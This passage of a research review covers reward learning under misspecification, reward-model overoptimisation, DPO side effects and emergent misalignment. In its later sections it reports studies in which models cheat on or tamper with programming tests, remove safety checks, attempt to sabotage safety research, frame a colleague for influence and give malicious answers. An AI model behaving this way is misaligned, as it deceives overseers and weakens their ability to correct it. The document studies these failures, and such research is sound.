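Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's quirks have to fall exactly where the learner looks. They also prove a more encouraging result, averaged over the datasets that a person might produce:

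expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The result requires strong log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameter changes. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises cannot become attractive again. Many simple human models meet this condition, but the paper gives a navigation task that breaks it. In that task, going up is best when the parameter is low or high, but not in between.

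Because the limit applies to the squared error, even a small divergence can allow a sizeable error. With c at 1, a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.14, and reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the allowed error only tenfold.

Strong preferences also weaken the limit. If the unknown parameter is the reward gap between two answers, c can be no larger than the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the range considered, where p is the preference probability. This makes 2/c at least 102 if the range extends to a 98% preference, and at least about 20,000 if it extends to 99.99%. The limit weakens because the Bradley-Terry curve is flat where p is near 0 or 1, which also causes the instability that Xu and Kankanhalli describe.

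Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged chance or were still learning a task. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity. The error in the inferred reward consistently shrank as the model of human behaviour more closely matched the real behaviour. However, each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, while a moral question may involve many values.

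### Different values behind the same behaviour

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is much more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate count a human model as robust only if it guarantees that the inferred reward will be close to the true one. They measure closeness by the STARC distance described earlier, which is about 0.5 for unrelated reward functions and 1 for those that rank all policies in opposite orders.

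One of their examples, which has three states, fits the brother's case. A man can either report his brother at once, which is worth 1.0 to him, or speak to his brother first and settle the matter a step later. The discount factor γ multiplies the reward of the later step. The table compares two sets of values he might have.

| Possible values | Speaking to him | Settling it later | Total at γ = 0.90 | Total at γ = 0.91 |
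|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.040 | 1.046 |
| Extreme | 9.5 | −9.4 | 1.040 | 0.946 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor γ of 0.90 cannot tell the moderate values from the extreme ones, because both make speaking first worth 1.04. If his real discount factor is 0.91, the moderate values still favour speaking first, but the extreme ones favour reporting at once. More observations of the same choice would not help, since the learner expects both sets of values to produce the same behaviour.

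Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause this problem in any environment where actions make a difference. None of the usual human models can then guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what the person expects to result from each action.

Small errors in the observed behaviour are worse still, because they leave no guarantee below a distance of 1. Two people with opposite values who both care very little about the outcome will act almost at random, so a learner could easily confuse them. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward function can contain large numbers and still give hardly any reason to prefer one policy to another.

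These are also worst cases. The extreme values in the table come from moving 10 units of reward from the later step to the earlier one, adjusted for discounting. A move of less than 4.6 would not reverse the choice at γ = 0.91, and the move would have to exceed 40 if the real discount factor were 0.901. A learner that considered only moderate values would avoid the mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might help, but the person's true values would have to be among those the learner considers.

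Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small divergence in behaviour, and therefore a small expected error in the reward. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity in the table.

Misjudging how noisy people's choices are only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, so it does not count as an error under the STARC measure. It would still matter for a chatbot trained with a fixed β.

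### The claim that value is fragile

Suppose inference has gone well and the learned values are nearly right. A measure still becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it, a principle known as Goodhart's law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew a drastic conclusion of this kind in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.

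Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but without the wish to avoid repetition, might replay one highly optimised experience for the rest of time. He adds that not every loss of a single component of value would be fatal, but that more than one component is essential in this way. He is therefore writing about missing components of value, and says little about shifts of a few percentage points in a preference. Most of the essay's argument relies on his earlier posts.

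*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them, and fragile only in their initial definition. An AI that maximised the sum of human values and some other value could still create a good world. This depends on the relative scale of the two values, because a large enough gain in the other value would outweigh any loss to people.

### Leaving out something people value

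*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an AI system that optimises an objective including only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In the model, people want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because any resources still spent on it could have raised an included one.

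Their example is a system that recommends online content. People equally value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table assumes that no attribute can fall below zero and that the omitted ones start high.

| Stage | Each included attribute | Each omitted attribute | Objective | Total value to people |
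|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best for people | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Best for the objective | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the objective helps people until all four attributes are equal, but further optimisation eventually leaves them worse off than at the start. The damage is limited because the omitted attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if one of these attributes could fall far enough, the final value would drop below any given level. This result requires that, within the limits on resources, gains in some attributes cannot make up for unlimited losses in others.

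The model describes moral advice well only where values compete. If training rewarded a chatbot for legal accuracy and ignored kindness, the chatbot would become unkind only if unkind answers scored higher for accuracy, and an answer can often be both accurate and kind.

### Catastrophic proxies

Cross and colleagues study proxies that include everything that matters but get some detail wrong. They define an optimiser as any process that turns a starting distribution over states of the world into a new one, based on the optimiser's power and the agent's value function. At zero power, the distribution stays the same. As power grows, the agent's expected value never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states whose value is close to the maximum. One such optimiser has the same formula as a chatbot's best policy under a penalty, with power equal to 1/β, where β is the weight of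 the penalty.

A value function is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and starting distribution, enough optimisation power brings expected human value down to η or below. It is called "catastrophic" if η is the lowest value available. The loss can still be small. If the only possible answers were reporting the brother and speaking to him privately, with human values of 2.0 and 1.8, a value function that favoured speaking to him would be catastrophic even though the loss would be only 0.2.

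Their simplest theorem covers a finite world with values between 0 and 1, where people value some states more than others but rate none at 1. Training guarantees only that the agent disagrees with people on at most a given share of states. A catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when that share is large enough to allow disagreement on one state. If no disagreement is allowed, the agent's values are the human ones, but if one is allowed, the agent could give the worst state a value of 1, above every other state.

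In the railway junction described earlier, people value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, the two settings with one unnecessary turn at 0.7 and 0.4, and the collision at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the collision at 1.0. The next table shows the effect of optimising the agent's values when all four settings start out equally likely.

| β | Chance of a collision | Average value to people |
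|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | below 0.001 |

Perfect states, which people rate at the maximum value of 1, offer some protection because the agent cannot rank the collision above any that it also rates at 1. If people use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy would have to misjudge every perfect state and at least one other state. Reward models have no maximum score, so this protection would not apply to them.

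Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, no finite degree of accuracy rules out a catastrophic proxy. Suppose values vary continuously between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's by more than some tolerance in only a tiny share of sampled states. However small the tolerance and the share, some proxy that meets this guarantee is catastrophic. They construct one by adding a spike to the value function at the worst state, so narrow that sampling almost never hits it. Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward, which gave extra reward at one remote spot in a maze, worked in a similar way. The theorem assumes that the samples are spread out. If they always included the worst state, the agent could not be wrong about it, but proxies that led to states almost as bad would still exist.

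A third result, closer to moral disagreement, concerns an agent that cares about every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when people value some Pareto-optimal outcome at η or less. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

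If the attributes in the brother's case are legal duty and family loyalty, reporting him and speaking to him privately may both be Pareto-optimal, and an AI with the wrong trade-off could choose either. It would not choose the insult under any trade-off, because the insult serves neither value. The harm a wrong trade-off can do therefore depends on the worst Pareto-optimal answer, which may be defensible. An outcome with the lowest possible value can be Pareto-optimal only if no other outcome is better or worse than it on every attribute, which Cross and colleagues consider unnatural.

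### Whether training would find the error

The three theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spike as not particularly natural. To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know how often training produces each possible value function.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, under conditions it specifies, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. The argument concerns AIs acting in complex environments, which is quite different from a chatbot answering a question about tax fraud.

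This is consistent with the 2ε limit on regret, because ε is the largest error on any state. The agent at the junction misjudges the value of the collision by 1.0, the full width of the scale, so the limit allows any loss. If training had guaranteed an error of at most 0.05 on every setting, a fully optimising agent would have sent both trains straight on, but checking a sample of settings cannot provide that guarantee.

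Another objection is that the theorems assume unlimited optimisation. Suppose a larger junction has a million settings, all equally likely at first, and the agent values the collision at 1.0 and every other setting at 0.9. The chance of a collision is below one in 100,000 when β is 0.05, 2% when β is 0.01, and 99.8% when β is 0.005. The collision becomes likely once β falls below the collision's lead in value divided by the natural logarithm of the number of settings, which is about 0.007. Rarity therefore protects people from weak optimisation, but the protection grows slowly as errors become rarer. If the error were a thousand times rarer, a β only a third smaller would make the collision likely.

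Training may never reach such a rare state. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with β at 0.005 and 600 steps. Each step used 64 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, for a total of about 307,000 answers. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance each time would have about a 26% chance of appearing at least once during the run, unless training on similar answers had already made it more likely. The formula for the best policy doesn't include this sampling limit, so it overstates the danger from isolated errors. Training is more likely to encounter an error that covers a whole style of answer.

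### Measurements of overoptimisation

True performance can fall as optimisation continues, even without a deliberately built spike. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human raters were too expensive for so many measurements, so a "gold" reward model replaced them and labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold reward first rose and then stalled or fell.

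*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for DPO and related methods. In place of a gold reward it used GPT-4's judgement of how often the trained model's answers were better. Both sets of results fit the formula

gain = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the models and the data. The formula implies a gentle decline at first. At twice the divergence that gives the largest gain, about 92% of that gain remains. At 7.4 times that divergence, none of it does.

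Behaviour can also change abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine slightly wrong rewards in four simulated environments. Some of the rewards included the right goals, such as commuting time and smooth driving in traffic, but gave them the wrong weights. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four cases behaviour changed suddenly as the agents became more capable. The reward stayed the same during these sudden changes, so they do not show that a small change in reward can cause one.

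A simple calculation shows why some errors matter more than others. Suppose the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model scores each answer as its true value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The system uses best-of-n sampling, which means it generates n answers and picks the one with the highest score. In the last column of the table, one answer in every 1,000 is disastrous, with a true value of −5 and a score of 10.

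| Answers drawn | True value with ordinary errors | True value with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

Ordinary errors reduce the benefit of optimisation but never reverse it. Rare disasters hardly matter with 16 answers but dominate with 1,000, so a developer who tested with only 16 would have little warning of them.

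*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. It shows that a reward model's errors on the highest-scoring answers affect the trained policy far more than its other errors. If the reward model is accurate on ordinary answers but not on these, results may look acceptable while the policy is close to the reference policy, then collapse as it moves away.

The amount of preference data determines how far optimisation can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They conclude that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

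√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. A larger K risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

Under this rule, increasing the number of comparisons (M) from 1,000 to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gains, compared with 57.1% for M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more clearly than they support the square root.

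Aouad and colleagues chose the best stopping point for each proxy, so the rule describes what a developer could achieve by stopping at the right moment. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy, and they leave human preferences and policy training for later work.

These studies of language models all report averages over many prompts, which can hide reversals on a few topics. None focuses on value-laden questions.

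### Limiting the damage

Developers usually protect against errors in the learned reward by penalising the model for departing from the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that smaller penalties are associated with more reward hacking, in which the model scores well by exploiting those errors. A larger penalty also prevents some of the real improvement, and a developer without access to the true reward has to guess the best balance.

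Comparing several reward models can reveal errors that would go unnoticed with only one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles of reward models as a way to estimate uncertainty, since the models tend to disagree where the data gives little guidance. Suppose one of three reward models scores the insult at 12 by mistake and the other two score it at −2. The average is 2.7, higher than the 2.0 for reporting the brother, but a cautious developer who used the lowest score, −2, would still reject the insult.

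The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they share a base model or training data. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble also can't settle a value-laden question. If its members disagree about whether the man should report his brother, that may show the question is close, but not which answer to give.

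Developers can also correct the reward during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who regularly update the objective can, in theory, keep benefiting even though every version leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, in practice, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* proposes spot checks instead. A more trusted reward model examines a sample of the answers, and training penalises the policy for any score that this check does not support. The paper concludes that frequent checks reduce these unsupported scores.

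Another approach is to stop searching for the highest-scoring answer. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share of the reference policy's answers, for example the top 10%. With that share, no answer can become more than 10 times as likely as under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, the quantilizer gives it at most once in 100,000, however high its score.

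Limiting divergence alone does not give this guarantee. This quantilizer's divergence from the reference policy is ln 10, or about 2.3, but another policy with the same divergence could give the disastrous answer 20% of the time.

The quantilizer passes up the very best answers, and it is only as safe as the reference policy it draws from. It also doesn't make the advice more stable when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the reference policy recommends reporting the brother half the time and speaking to him the other half, and every wording of the first recommendation scores slightly higher than every wording of the second. The top 10% of answers then all recommend reporting him, but a tiny change in the scores could make them all recommend speaking to him.

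Unlike a quantilizer, a penalty responds to the size of the reward gap, so a large enough β keeps a tiny change in scores from having much effect on the advice. But a penalty protects less well against large errors. If the reward model overrates a disastrous answer by 20 points, training at β = 1 makes that answer hundreds of millions of times more likely relative to the others, while the quantilizer makes it at most 10 times as likely as before.

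## How a narrow change spreads to other ethical questions

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one kind of answer can also change its answers on topics absent from the training data. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they treat each question separately, as if new feedback about a brother's tax fraud affected no other answers.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" and getting "Yes"

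The simplest form of this problem occurs within a single question. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer only relative to the rejected one, so its loss can improve even if both probabilities fall. When both fall, other answers must become more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

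Models were shown a statement and trained to say in one word whether they agreed with it. They were then trained with DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected word. The table gives the largest falls in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
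| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to harmless variants of the chosen word. When the two words meant nearly the same thing, words with the opposite meaning gained probability.

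A narrow change spreads because of how a model scores words. The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and one for the prompt, and it multiplies the two to get the word's score. To favour "No" over "Never", a training step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the first number in each word's vector stands for denial and the second for emphasis. "Never" is a stronger and more emphatic denial than "No", so this direction, say (−1, −1), points away from both denial and emphasis.

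| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.135 |
| Never | (3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.864 |

Training makes "No" about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, as intended, but the model now outputs "Yes". The vectors in this example are invented, but Razin and colleagues prove the general result. The chosen word loses more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected word's, and the words that gain the most are those most aligned with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

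For longer answers, a similarity score can be computed from the model's internal representations of the two answers. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of the chosen answers always fell more for groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the size of this drop.

Researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to try to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two responses to every request, and the training data favoured refusals over compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests not used in training. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least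 similar responses prevented the drop.

Moral comparisons can have the same structure. If raters compare two versions of the advice to speak to the brother privately, DPO might make the chatbot more likely to recommend reporting him, even though raters never compared that answer with any other. But similar answers don't always cause a reversal. When Bhatia and colleagues ran DPO on pairs with nearly the same stance, stances mostly changed little. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often harmless in general training, since DPO usually improves performance there.

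### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much wider spread, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

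One control in the original study paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

How often the misalignment appeared depended on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, object that the original researchers chose the eight afterwards because those questions showed interesting behaviour.

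The test also has a high threshold for misalignment. A second language model rates each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. A chatbot that switched from advising someone to speak to the brother to advising them to report him would probably not count as misaligned. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how plainly bad behaviour spreads than of which side a model takes on a value-laden question.

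### Rewarding wrong answers

Misalignment can also spread through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers instead of giving it thousands of bad answers to imitate, as fine-tuning does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on one topic, such as health, law or car maintenance. As training continued, the models gave more malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

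The answers also became less coherent, so the researchers judged each model at the latest point where fewer than 5% of its answers were incoherent. They still found significant misalignment on many topics.

To test how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 example answers, varying the proportion that were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but even mild misalignment didn't appear in the programming tests until 75% of the examples contained insecure code.

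Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can rarely give misaligned answers to standard questions but give them often when a prompt resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the programming examples. Under the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

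In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### When cheating earns the reward

Developers seldom reward wrong answers on purpose, but they may do so by accident when a model learns to exploit a flaw in the grading. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that learned to cheat this way in production programming environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that those models went on to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and try to sabotage safety research.

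A narrow change sometimes spreads less widely. Wang and colleagues tested an o3-mini model that had also learned to tamper with its programming tests. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, the same as a version trained with a stricter grader. But it was more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer.

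Jose and Stastny independently replicated the finding that a narrow change in training can have broad effects. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. The prompt hinted at the loopholes, and the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. These models became more misaligned as they cheated more often, while models that never learned to cheat did not.

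The misalignment tests included a scenario in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague for a regulatory violation to increase its own influence, which has little to do with programming. The scenarios were designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, so it would probably be less common in ordinary conversations.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which in their experiment meant adding an instruction during training that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment did not appear. Jose and Stastny also found that inoculated models scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

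The method also works with example answers. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues added one general instruction telling the model it was malicious. This almost eliminated the spread from three narrow datasets, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report a drop from roughly 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that an instruction protects better if it strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour before training.

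In one unsuccessful replication, Golechha and colleagues, whose misalignment tests Jose and Stastny adapted, reported no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they studied.

A more basic objection is that the instruction may hide the behaviour instead of preventing it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models with an added sentence that encouraged them to use a loophole. The models used the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the sentence and almost never without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an argument that a fixed training instruction makes a trait depend on features of the prompt, so the trait may seem to be gone only because the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

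Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify as Hitler 31% of the time when prompts used a particular format. They then tested inoculation, which adds an instruction during training. Most of the inoculated models identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but nearly 100% of the time with it. An instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the persona back too.

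The problem was smaller when a model trained on answers it had written itself, as in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation instruction was repeated after training, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, instructions that were only similar no longer triggered any misalignment.

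### Inferring what sort of author would write this

One explanation for both the spread and the effect of permission is that training changes the kind of author the model imitates. Pretraining exposes a model to text by many kinds of people. Unless there is an innocent reason for it, such as a teacher's request, a security flaw is evidence of a careless or malicious author, who would probably also behave badly elsewhere.

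A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this account. Suppose there are three kinds of author: careful everywhere, harmful everywhere, and harmful only about cars. A careful author gives bad advice 1% of the time and a harmful one 90% of the time. The third kind gives bad advice 90% of the time about cars and 1% of the time about other subjects. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities.

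| Evidence | Careful everywhere | Harmful everywhere | Harmful about cars only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Five bad answers about cars | almost 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Five bad answers about cars, two good answers on other subjects | almost 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Five bad answers about cars that the user asked for | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, any author would have complied, so the answers are no evidence of which kind of author wrote them. The second and third rows match the experiments with mixed data. An author who is harmful in general and one who is harmful only about cars are equally likely to give bad answers about cars, so those answers leave the odds at the initial 3 to 1. Good answers on other subjects make the narrower explanation more likely, and the model then behaves badly only when something in the prompt resembles the bad data.

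Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and some results fit this account poorly. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. If it had accepted this view, learning to cheat should not have been evidence that it had a bad character. But the four runs that learned to cheat after training on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without removing an older association between cheating and bad character.

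The control in which users request insecure code for a class is also weaker than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions resembled those requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

### A persona inside the model

If models imitate different kinds of author, researchers should be able to find signs of this in a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad answers. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

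Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the main test detected any misalignment. Some of the o3-mini models trained to give wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

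Such features, like the leanings towards "love" and "freedom", seem to come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

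Nadaf tested whether misalignment needs such a persona to spread. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical text, presented first as the work of a reckless speaker and then as the work of a careful one. He derived a small set of directions from the difference in the model's internal activity, and these were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

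However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result may show only that the model could not learn the bad advice at all. Nadaf studied a single model, and researchers disagree about how uniform the mechanism is. Other work has found similar directions in separately trained models, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this does not show whether the same components produce the behaviour in each.

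### Whether the general lesson is easier to learn

A different explanation is that training may find a general change more easily than a narrow one. A general shift towards harmful answers fits every example in a dataset of bad medical advice. To be harmful only about medicine, a model must also learn to limit harmful answers to medical questions. Training may therefore produce the general shift even though the data don't require it.

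Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong case, which suggests that such narrow solutions are hard to reach by ordinary training, although other methods might find them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that used a penalty based on Kullback-Leibler divergence to look for changes that avoid the broad misalignment.

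This explanation is compatible with the persona account, because strengthening an existing persona may be the easy general change. It is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the inference account, in which training can easily change the model's inference about the author. If that version were right, moving the model along the persona directions would hardly affect its performance on ordinary text. But Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along these directions as along random ones.

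Nadaf also compared the inference account with the idea that breadth is a by-product, because some parameters that serve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. He kept the amount of bad data fixed but spread it over four subjects instead of one. If each subject had only its own side effects, this should have diluted them. Instead, broad misalignment increased more than he could explain by adding up the separate effects or by the greater variety of the data. This favours inference, since bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a generally bad author.

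His evidence on intent is less clear. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational request. The difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After full training, the models given educational requests gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the models trained without them, the reverse of the original finding.

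### Failures to replicate and quick repairs

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters.

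Model size cannot be the whole explanation. In work by Turner and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on other data gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The type of training data also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent.

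Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment preserved 93% of the coding skill on average. They conclude that the misalignment results from training for too long.

This can be consistent with Nadaf's finding that the push begins at the first step, because the two studies used different measures. Nadaf tracked log-probabilities, while Schreiber and Goldstein scored the answers models gave. If the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −7 and rise steadily, the model gives such answers only 0.7% of the time at −5, but 12% of the time at −2. A change that starts immediately in the log-odds can therefore take a while to appear in the model's answers, and then seem sudden.

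Retraining can reverse the spread quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

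*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such quick recoveries. It also found almost immediate realignment at first, but traced most of it to differences in length between the good and bad training answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle and sensitive to superficial details of the data.

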